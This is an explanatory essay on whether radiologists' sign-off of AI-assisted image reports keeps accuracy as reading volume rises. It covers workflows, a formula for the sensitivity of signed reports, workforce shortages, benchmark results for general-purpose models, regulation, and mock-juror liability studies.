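# Radiologist sign-off on AI-assisted image reading, and whether it keeps accuracy as volume rises

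## How images are read and signed, and where AI enters

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in diagnosing disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. The radiologist interprets the images and writes a report. The report becomes final at sign-off, when the radiologist formally approves it and becomes responsible for its contents.

By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, found that 75% of departments use AI. Some tools move urgent cases up the queue, some mark suspicious spots on the image, and some write the report. Most hospitals still require a radiologist to approve the result,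 but they also buy AI partly so that each radiologist can get through more cases. A radiologist who spends half as long on each case may not catch as many errors. Judging the evidence on this requires knowing roughly what happens to an image between the scan and the signature.

### A chest X-ray

A man sees his doctor about a cough that has lasted six weeks. The doctor (the referrer) requests a chest X-ray and writes down the symptoms and the question the image should answer. A radiographer (in the US, a radiologic technologist) checks the request, positions the patient and takes the X-ray. The man goes home, while the image goes into the hospital's image archive, usually called PACS, and the case joins a worklist.

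Perhaps minutes or days later, a radiologist opens the case, which contains the image, the referrer's note, and any earlier images and reports. She checks the lungs, the heart, the ribs and the areas where bone can obscure a small tumour, compares the image with any previous one, and dictates her findings and conclusions. Then she proofreads the report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) treats this as vital, because omitting "no" or writing "left lung" instead of "right lung" can do real harm. She signs the report, and it goes to the referrer. The standards encourage hospitals to delay its release for up to two minutes so that she can fix typing errors. Once somebody else has opened the report, any change must be recorded as an amendment.

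A reading is one radiologist's review of one patient's images, ending in a judgement. This X-ray has had a single reading. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* defines turnaround time as the time from the examination until a verified report reaches the referring clinician. Other measurements start from the order. Both include the wait in the queue, which for a plain X-ray is often far longer than the few minutes a radiologist spends looking at it, so a department can cut its turnaround time without anyone reading faster. Throughput measures reading speed as the number of cases each radiologist completes in a given time.

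Under the federal rule for US hospitals, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation* (2025), the radiologist or other practitioner "must sign reports of his or her interpretations". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that inspects hospitals against that rule, specifies in its *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) that the signature must come from the practitioner "who reads and evaluates the findings of the study" and may be electronic. One Ohio hospital's policy, the University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023), gives the purpose of the signature as verifying that reports are accurate. By signing, then, the radiologist attests to having looked at the images and judged them, and accepts responsibility for that judgement. The responsibility is easy to enforce because the radiologist's name is on the report, but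 it is harder to check how the images were read, since a signature doesn't record how long the radiologist looked or at which parts.

The two countries differ on who else may read images. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that radiographers and other non-doctors report some images, within teams led by a consultant radiologist. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, does not allow this, even for a draft that only the radiologist will see. It treats a text as an interpretation because of its content and the thinking that produced it, regardless of who reads it. The wording refers to members of staff, so it seems not to cover drafts by software, though the reasoning would fit them fairly well.

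### A screening mammogram

A breast screening programme might invite a 55-year-old woman who has no symptoms. A radiographer X-rays each breast. The programme then needs a decision more than a description of the images. It either tells her that all is well until the next round or recalls her for further tests, which may mean more images, an ultrasound or a biopsy.

European programmes generally use double reading. Two radiologists judge the same images, in many programmes without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagree, a third reader or a joint discussion decides. The result therefore doesn't depend on one radiologist's signature, and one reader may catch a cancer that the other overlooks. In the US, a single reading is the norm.

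Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer (these numbers are invented but plausible). The programme recalls 8 of the 10, along with 40 healthy women. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it calls positive, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it calls negative, is 950 out of 990, or 96%. The recall rate is 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%. Five in six of the recalled women have no cancer, despite the high specificity, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

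A screening programme learns about its false alarms within weeks, but its misses take years to surface. The two women with undetected cancers get a normal result, and their tumours are found either at the next screening round or earlier, through a symptom such as a lump. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Programmes track the number of interval cancers closely because it is the nearest thing they have to a count of the misses that matter. The count is imperfect because some interval cancers were not visible at the screen, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that the next round picks them up.

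Double reading takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women, plus a few more to settle disagreements. That total is the programme's reading workload, which is separate from throughput. If the programme decided that 800 of the women needed only one reading, the basic total would drop from 2,000 to 1,200, a cut of 40%, while each radiologist's throughput stayed the same. Much of the confusion about what AI "saves" comes from mixing up workload and throughput.

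### Where AI enters

In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divided the path from ordering a scan to following up the patient into nine stages. They found that AI research was concentrated in the later stages, especially image analysis and reporting, which are also the stages that matter for sign-off. In *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), the Royal College of Radiologists expected AI to be used there for triage and for detecting abnormalities, while radiologists continued to issue the report themselves. Software now also drafts reports, and some software issues them.

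A triage tool acts before the radiologist opens the image. In the case of the man with the cough, the software analyses his X-ray as soon as it arrives and, if it finds something that looks urgent, moves his case up the worklist, perhaps with a coloured flag. The radiologist then reads the image much as she would without the tool, so her signature means the same thing. Triage errors mostly cause harm through delay, when the software misses an urgent finding and the patient's case sinks down the list. In breast screening, triage can also determine how many radiologists read a case. There, one radiologist reads and signs a low-risk mammogram that two would otherwise have read, though her task looks the same on screen.

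A detection tool puts marks or scores on the image itself, such as a box around a possible nodule or a number for the likelihood of cancer. The radiologist who signs has to decide whether each mark is right and also search the rest of the image, where no mark prompts her to look. The timing of the marks matters too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a draft for consultation, asks for the AI analysis to be complete and available before a human reporter starts, so the radiologist may never see the image before seeing the AI's findings. Another design would hold the marks back until she had formed her own opinion. Actual hospitals are less orderly than either design. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026), an article built around a company that sells a remedy, describes a chest CT for which one tool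 writes into the image archive, another posts a score in its own worklist and a third needs a separate login, with the results arriving at different points in the reading.

When AI drafts the report, the radiologist edits and signs existing text instead of writing her own. Omissions are hard to spot in a draft. If the software has overlooked a nodule, for example, she sees only a fluent paragraph about clear lungs. Drafts also tend to list normal findings (heart size normal, no fluid around the lungs, no broken ribs), and each item amounts to a claim that someone checked. The Royal College of Radiologists says that reports must identify AI-generated content, that a named human author must review, verify and approve it, and that nobody should use an AI-generated format "to imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". As the CMS guidance is worded, the radiologist must read and evaluate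 the study itself, so one who read the draft carefully but barely glanced at the images would not have done what her signature attests.

Under autonomous reporting, the software issues the final report and no radiologist reads the images. Proposals usually confine it to images that the software classifies as clearly normal, and one such product already has European certification for chest X-rays. Radiologists see only the cases that the software does not clear. No radiologist signs the cleared cases, so responsibility for a mistake in one cannot rest with a radiologist who examined the image. Autonomous reporting conflicts with the law in England. According to the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*, only qualified and trained people can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure to ionising radiation, which includes X-rays, mammograms and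 CT, and AI may support their decision but not replace it.

### What the signature adds to the AI's accuracy

A radiologist's sign-off raises sensitivity above that of the AI tool alone when she finds more of the patients the tool missed than she wrongly dismisses among those it flagged. For example, if 100 patients have the disease and the tool has a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 80 of them and misses 20. If the radiologist accepts 95% of the correct flags, she keeps 76 and wrongly dismisses 4. If her catch rate, the share of missed patients she finds, is 70%, she adds 14, and the signed reports identify 90 of the 100 patients. If her catch rate is 40%, she adds 8, and the total is 84.

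In general,

S = s·a + (1 − s)·c

where S is the sensitivity of the signed reports, s is the sensitivity of the AI, a is the share of the AI's correct detections that the radiologist accepts, and c is the catch rate.

The AI on its own would have identified a share s. The signature improves on that only if S is greater than s, and rearranging gives the condition

c > s(1 − a)/(1 − s).

In the example, the radiologist rejects 4 of the tool's correct detections, so to detect more patients than the tool alone she has to find more than 4 of the 20 it missed, a modest catch rate of above 0.20. If the tool's sensitivity improves to 95% and she still rejects correct detections at the same rate, she rejects 4.75 per 100 patients and has only 5 missed patients left to find, so her catch rate has to exceed 0.95.

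| AI sensitivity (s) | Correct detections accepted (a) | Catch rate (c) | Sensitivity of signed reports (S) | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The last row matters most for good tools. Raising the acceptance of correct detections from 95% to 99% lowers the break-even point from 0.95 to 0.19. A radiologist using a weak tool mainly needs to find what it missed, while one using a strong tool also needs to accept its correct findings.

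A radiologist can catch some of the software's misses without the two together outperforming the software alone, which complicates a common argument for keeping the radiologist. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that detects 95% of the lung nodules on a chest CT, where radiologists detect 90%. He pointed out that the radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the tool misses, because they make different errors. He is surely right, which means that c is above zero. But if the radiologist dismisses one in twenty of the tool's correct detections, she would need to find 95% of the nodules it missed just to match the tool's accuracy, and she finds only 90% of nodules in general.

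Nor can a and c be set separately, because both depend on how much the radiologist trusts the tool. A radiologist who comes to trust it will probably accept more of its correct marks, which raises a. She may also take the absence of a mark as reassurance, which lowers c. This is one form of automation bias, the habit of following a machine where one's own careful judgement would have been right. At the extreme, a radiologist who signs whatever the software produces has a = 1 and c = 0, so S = s, the sensitivity of autonomous reporting.

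Developers routinely measure s, since that takes only the software and a set of images with known answers. Measuring a and c requires observing radiologists as they use the tool, but most studies test algorithms in isolation, according to the narrative review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. The break-even point compares the signed report with the AI alone, not with a radiologist working unaided. In the second row of the table, a radiologist who would find 88% of disease unaided does worse with the tool, even though her signed report improves on the AI alone.

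The formula leaves out false alarms, which can easily outweigh everything in the table. If an AI tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% reads the images of the same 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, it flags 99 healthy women. A radiologist who dismisses two-thirds of those flags spares 66 women a needless recall. With a = 0.95 and c = 0.40, she also lowers sensitivity from 95% to about 92%. For about every 3,600 women, that means one more missed cancer and about 240 fewer false alarms. A signature that fails the break-even test on sensitivity may therefore still be worth having, though people will disagree about whether this trade is a good one.

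### How much there is to read

All this matters more because radiologists have little time to spare. In the US, their numbers have only roughly kept up with the population, which is ageing and needs more scans per head. A Yale study from August 2026, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. That is a rise of 12%, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people.

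US forecasts suggest that the shortage of radiologists will persist without getting much worse. The American College of Radiology cites a federal projection that supply will meet 90% of demand in 2038. Its research arm, the Neiman Institute, expects 20.9% more radiologists by 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at the rate seen since the pandemic, and expects imaging to grow by between 17% (MRI) and 25% (CT). The rate of leaving more than doubled from 1.1% a year in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*, in Applied Radiology, covers an institute projection with higher growth in supply, at 25.7%, and a similar conclusion. The demand figures in that projection assume that each person will keep having as many scans as today, which looks optimistic.

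The UK is in a worse position. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if present trends continue. The growth rates are more reliable, because the college campaigns for more radiologists and any shortfall depends on what level of staffing is considered safe. In the latest year the consultant workforce grew by 4.3%, while complex imaging in England (mostly CT and MRI) grew by 9%. Over five years the averages were 3.9% and 5.9% a year. That amounts to about 10% more complex scans per radiologist than five years earlier, although the starting year, 2020, was a pandemic year and may exaggerate the growth. Complex scans also rose from 22% of all scans in 2019 to 28% now, and a complex CT can take far longer to report than a plain X-ray.

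The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH, a UK trial of AI in breast screening, when it was about to start recruiting, but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. For now, the NHS covers part of the shortfall by paying for outside reporting companies, extra sessions and temporary doctors. It spent £362 million on these in 2025, more than twice the figure for 2021. The remaining scans either wait or go to the consultants already in post, who spend about 48% of their working time on reporting.

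## The case for a radiologist's signature on every report

The organisations that measure the radiologist shortage also want a radiologist to take responsibility for every report. The American College of Radiology (2025), in comments to the White House's science policy office, wrote that licensed users of AI should "take responsibility for the hybrid medical practice" of people and software. It said that even future autonomous systems should run only under these users' oversight. In 2026 the college's council approved guidelines on imaging AI, announced in *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The text put to the council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reserves AI tools for licensed physicians who could do the same work without them. It also advises against storing or sharing AI output unless such a physician has incorporated it into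 a report.

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The college and the professional bodies for radiographers and for medical physicists and engineers also argued in *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution* that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". Delegates at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology heard that the human is ultimately responsible for what the AI misses, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026). However, in a survey of European Society of Radiology members cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for an AI system's error, while another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

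Researchers whose results favour AI often also support radiologist sign-off. Jessie Gommers, first author of the full results of MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). This describes the trial fairly but is weak evidence against removing the radiologist. No group of women in MASAI went without one, so the trial cannot show how such a group would have fared. The trial could equally be used to argue that many mammograms need one reading instead of the two they used to get.

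Few of these bodies defend the signature as a permanent principle. In a 2020 letter, two American radiology societies asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to develop a regulatory route for autonomous software yet, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. The American college now discusses the conditions under which such software might run, and the British one expects that it could play a greater role in time, with more evidence required as the software becomes more autonomous. Both colleges represent people whose work is at stake, but their opponents have interests too, so the arguments need judging on their merits. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, is ready to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allows it, and he presents this partly as a way to save money, according to Radiology Business'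 *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

### Different mistakes

Radiologists and software make different errors, as Langlotz pointed out, but a radiologist who has already seen the software's marks may repeat some of its errors.

The argument also depends on radiologists continuing to perform well relative to the software, and that comparison is changing fastest for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These models matter because they can attempt a diagnosis on any image, as a radiologist does. Hospitals mostly use narrower tools, each built for a few findings. According to the American College of Radiology's guidelines, nobody yet markets a general-purpose model for reading patients' images in the US.

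Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In its first version, released in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken radiologists in training. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers the second version, which tested 16 models on 200 cases in 2026 and added a measure of how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. At full confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses as many. Answering "I don't know" scores zero.

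The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose a model always answers with full confidence and gets 60% of cases right. It scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points per case, or 400 in total. If it instead answered "I don't know" on half the cases it gets wrong, it would score 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 points per case, or 800 in total, with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and nearly matched the radiologists, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over to a human. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

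In under a year, the gap in accuracy between radiologists and the best general model went from enormous to small, but radiologists still had a better sense of when they might be wrong. This supports having a person look at every image, at least for now. If a hospital sent radiologists only the cases on which the model was unsure, no one would check the cases where it was confidently wrong. The evidence will soon be out of date, because the companies have since released newer models, and a test that rewards admitting doubt gives them an obvious thing to improve. An exam of difficult diagnoses is also limited evidence about routine work, where most chest X-rays are normal or nearly so.

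### The patient's history

*Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, argues for keeping a radiologist in charge of the report mainly because findings have to be interpreted in clinical context. Radiologists consider symptoms, previous images, blood tests and tissue results. For example, a new shadow on a chest X-ray has a different meaning from one that was there six years ago. A useful report also recommends next steps, which depend on what the local hospital can offer.

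The radiologist's knowledge of the patient's context is a good argument against relying on a tool that sees only one image. It is a much weaker argument against software that can read the patient's record, which the American College of Radiology (2026) itself looks forward to. Its letter to the US health department describes a radiologist who finds an ambiguous spot on a patient's liver. A hypothetical AI system reads the earlier scans, pathology, clinical notes and laboratory results together and proposes possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each. That system has probably read more of the record than the radiologist has, which suggests that her advantage in context depended partly on which computer systems could exchange data.

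Giving the software more context could even make the signature harder to justify. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), two radiologists and an executive at GE HealthCare, wrote three rival forecasts of the job in 2035. They point out that future systems may combine images with genetic and pathology data, and that radiologists have no formal training in genetics. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the scan, but she cannot check a conclusion based on a gene panel in the same way, so her approval would cover something she is not qualified to judge.

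A signature does not show that the radiologist used the available context, such as earlier scans. Opening and comparing those scans takes time, and the comparison is easy to cut short when the queue is long.

### New scanners and new patients

An AI tool can become less accurate, without showing any error message, after a hospital replaces a scanner, starts serving a different population or installs a software update. The Royal College of Radiologists gives all three as reasons to keep monitoring a tool after installation, and its *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* explains how. In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology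 AI devices*.

A radiologist who looks at every image is a good defence against a sudden breakdown in the software. If a new scanner makes the software mark half of all healthy lungs, she will notice within hours. A slow decline is harder to detect. Suppose one patient in 100 has the disease and the tool's sensitivity slips from 90% to 80%. The tool then misses one extra case per 1,000 patients. A radiologist who reads images from 50 such patients a day would meet one extra miss every 20 working days, and would notice it only if she found the disease herself. No individual radiologist could distinguish so few extra misses from chance.

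The British and American radiology colleges both want to pool figures from many hospitals. The British college proposes a single national monitoring system, and the American one runs a registry called Assess-AI. These statistics can't fully replace radiologists' readings, because Assess-AI works partly by comparing the AI's output with radiologists' reports. A random sample of readings would probably be enough, but the radiologists in it need to judge the images for themselves. If they have come to rely on the tool, agreement between the two will stay high while both miss the same cancers.

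In comments on the exemption request, the American College of Radiology (2026) warned that most practices, especially small ones, may lack the resources to verify a tool independently and will rely on the manufacturer's assurances. At those practices, the radiologist's own reading of the image may be the only independent check on the tool.

### Someone to answer for the result

Under the Royal College's draft guidance, radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they used AI. The American guidelines assign liability to both the practice and the physician. Patients seem to want something similar. In polling for the Royal College, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology in some form, provided there was enough clinical oversight.

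But an injured patient needs someone to hold responsible, and that could be a company or a hospital. In its position paper, the Royal College says there is little case law on healthcare AI and calls for a national deliberation on liability. It wants several models considered, including joint liability of the manufacturer with either the hospital or the government, and sole liability of the manufacturer where a tool works autonomously. Under any of these, a patient could claim compensation for an error in a report that no radiologist had signed.

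Requiring a named radiologist's signature makes someone with a reputation and a licence to lose accountable for the report. The case for this depends on the radiologist having had a real chance to prevent the harm. Beger and colleagues ask what should happen when the AI is wrong in a way that the radiologist could not reasonably have caught, and the colleges' documents don't contain an answer. In the bleakest of their three forecasts, a large remote workforce approves AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay, because the system still needs a human to sign. Every report would still have an accountable signatory, even if that person had no real chance to catch the error.

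### What the law asks for

US hospital rules, as federal inspectors apply them, require the person who signs a report to have read and evaluated the imaging study. Few other rules require this so directly. Several rules that people cite in favour of mandatory sign-off regulate the software or the payment, and rest on the assumption that somebody reads the study but don't require it.

The FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell and for what purpose. Its rule on triage software, reproduced by FindLaw, covers products that alert clinicians to urgent images without marking a location on them. Such a product "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and runs alongside the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". A program that took normal X-rays off the radiologist's list would therefore fall outside this category, and its maker would need another route to market.

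Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, software that helps to diagnose cancer is "intended to aid in the characterization of lesions". Clearances for detection tools are often more explicit. Innolitics lists the record for a dental product, cleared in 2023, that is "not intended as a replacement for a complete dentist's review". All this wording assumes that a clinician reads the images. However, it binds the manufacturer, and the American college's guidelines accept that a practice may make an informed decision to use a tool outside its intended purpose.

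Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, gives hospitals a practical reason to keep physicians reading scans. For hospital patients, its rules (sections 415.102 and 415.120 of title 42 of the federal code) pay for a radiologist's interpretation only if a physician personally provided the service and there is a written report for the patient's record. The rules don't specify how long or how closely the physician must look. Medicare usually treats the AI itself as an office expense or folds it into an existing fee, a practice the American College of Radiology has complained about to the US health department. As the rules are worded, a hospital that let software report alone would have no physician's interpretation to bill for.

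Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include most radiology AI, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under another article, the hospital must assign this oversight to competent people. Some of those who commented on the forecasts by Beger and colleagues believed that the Act makes a radiologist's sign-off mandatory, but Article 14 does not require a human to examine each image. The legislators did require people to confirm every result in remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The duties for medical devices do not yet bind radiology departments. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August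 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

The UK rules on ionising radiation come closest to requiring a human reading, though the trained person who evaluates the image need not be a radiologist. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* says that software "cannot be used autonomously". The regulations do not cover ultrasound or MRI, because neither uses ionising radiation.

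Even for X-rays, a human evaluation is not always a radiologist's report. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), citing the Royal College's workforce survey for 2024, notes that a third of UK departments leave certain studies unreported or "auto-report" them, which usually means sending a standard text that leaves the doctor who ordered the image to interpret it. Oxipit sells autonomous reporting software, so it has a commercial interest in stressing this. The practice still complicates the case for a radiologist's signature on every report, because the alternative to software for those patients may be no radiology report at all.

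### What mock jurors punish

Courts have decided few cases about AI in radiology, so researchers have put invented ones to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first such experiment, by a team that included Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. For 652 of them it was a bleed in the brain, and for 682 a cancer in the chest. Each participant saw one of five versions and then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

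| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants siding against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than in the version without AI. It was slightly lower when the AI had missed the bleed too, but that difference was well within chance. Telling participants how often the AI errs helped the radiologist in every comparison, though much less in the cancer case.

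The second experiment varied how the radiologist used the AI. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes 282 participants who read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. In one version she interpreted the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her. In the other she interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it. When she interpreted it once, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when she did so twice. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the earlier study used the same case. In a rough comparison between the studies, participants blamed the radiologist about as often after an independent first look as when no AI was used. The experiment can't separate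 the benefit of looking first without the AI from that of looking twice.

These are individual opinions about a short written story. A real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates before it reaches a verdict, and most malpractice claims settle long before that. Still, the preference for doctors who follow the AI's advice isn't confined to Americans or laypeople. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

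Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. US adults gave the standard dose an average rating of 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For a non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. Ratings were therefore 0.42 points higher for either dose when the doctor agreed with the AI. German physicians also gave a lower rating to a doctor who chose the non-standard dose against the AI's advice (5.31) than to one who accepted the AI's standard-dose advice (6.03). The effect is modest, and even doctors who went against the AI scored above the midpoint, but it matches the result of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 experiment with 2,000 US adults that the new study set out to repeat.

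Suppose the AI flags something on a scan and the radiologist thinks the flag is false. If she overrules it and is wrong, she is in the worst row of the table. If she accepts it and is wrong, the patient has an unnecessary scan or biopsy, but the radiologist will rarely end up in court. So when in doubt, she has good reason to accept the flag. Baird told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

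This pressure makes the radiologist more likely to accept the tool's correct detections, which is very important when she signs off on a very accurate tool's work, but it also makes her more reluctant to dismiss the false ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 screened women, the greatest benefit of her check was sparing healthy women a recall, and fear of a lawsuit discourages her from doing that. Publishing error rates might reduce this effect. The mock jurors became more lenient when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, and in the screening example about nine in ten would be.

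Error rates have a different effect when the AI has found nothing. Participants who learned that only 1% of the tool's all-clears were wrong were much more willing to forgive a radiologist who had missed the same bleed. The more reliable the all-clears, the less legal risk a radiologist takes by not searching the image carefully. A one-in-three chance that each juror will side against the radiologist is still a strong reason to search, but the incentive is weakest on the cases the software missed, which is where the radiologist's catch rate matters.

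A radiologist who wants legal protection should apparently record her own opinion before looking at the AI's result. The Royal College's draft guidance recommends something similar, but only for trainees, with AI marks that they can switch off during a first look. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that interpreting each scan twice takes longer, and left each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk. A department that bought the software to get through more cases would lose some of the time it saved. More than half of the mock jurors still sided against the radiologist who had interpreted the scan twice.

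## The case that the signature becomes a formality as volume rises

Critics of mandatory sign-off mostly accept that a careful radiologist catches errors. They doubt that she will stay careful once her hospital has bought AI to get through more cases. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, objects that the policy asks doctors who are already short of time and attention to police the software as well. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

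1. AI saves labour only if the radiologist does less on each case.
2. What she drops is mostly her own search of the image.
3. The AI is rarely wrong, so skipping the search rarely has consequences for her.
4. Her catch rate therefore falls, while her signature looks the same as before.

### Where the saved time comes from

Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on a CT scan, six looking at it and four dictating the report (the figures are invented). If software drafts the report and she needs only one minute to edit it, each scan takes seven minutes. She can then report 43% more scans an hour while looking at each for as long as before. All the time saved comes from writing the report, so her catch rate has no obvious reason to fall.

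If the department then asks for 12 scans an hour, the radiologist has five minutes for each, and after a minute of editing she has four left for looking instead of six. People who responded to the forecasts by Beger and colleagues pointed out that digital image archives and voice recognition also saved time, which departments filled with more cases. Even if she looks at each case for as long as before, more cases mean more looking in a day, and only studies of workload can show whether accuracy falls.

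A screening programme that goes from two readers to one also saves labour without shortening any reading. So shortening each reading is not the only way AI can save labour, though a hospital's own figures should show whether it is the only way there.

### What a hurried radiologist skips

It takes a radiologist seconds to check a box that the software has drawn around a possible nodule, but to check that the software was right to draw nothing, she has to search the whole image, as she would have done without it. If she has to spend less time looking, most of the time she can save is in the unmarked areas. This is probably the strongest step in the argument.

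Research on other kinds of automation supports the same conclusion. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that people fail to act when an automated system gives no alert, and that they give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights, often without realising it. Much of that evidence comes from judges, law students and members of the public, so experiments that give radiologists incorrect AI output are a better guide to how radiologists behave.

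Time pressure gives radiologists another reason, besides the legal ones, not to dispute the AI's marks. In Toro-Tobon's example, a doctor who overrules the AI's flag on what she takes to be a harmless thyroid cyst has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, all of which takes time. A radiologist in a hurry may therefore search less and dispute fewer marks, which would increase both misses and false alarms.

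### How rarely the AI's misses turn up

Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI misses a fifth of those cancers. It then misses 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist encounters one the AI missed about once in 833 readings, or six times a year if she does 5,000 readings.

With a catch rate of 70%, she finds about four of the six cancers. If she searches half as well, she finds about two. A good check therefore finds about two more cancers a year than a poor one. She will learn of most of the cancers she misses late or never, and she may work somewhere else by the time one surfaces.

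She would learn little even from a complete record of the year. By chance alone, a radiologist with a true catch rate of 70% would find two or fewer of the six in about one year in 14, and one with a true rate of 35% would find three or more in about one year in three.

If a thorough search takes one extra minute per mammogram, the radiologist spends an extra 83 hours a year on it, or about 40 hours for each additional cancer found. A screening programme might well consider that a good use of a week, but she experiences it as a week of looking at healthy breasts. Probably nobody would notice if she stopped searching so thoroughly.

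A radiologist will see the software make many mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. At a specificity of 90%, it raises roughly 80 false alarms for each cancer it misses. That experience gives her good reason to doubt its marks but hardly any to doubt it when it marks nothing.

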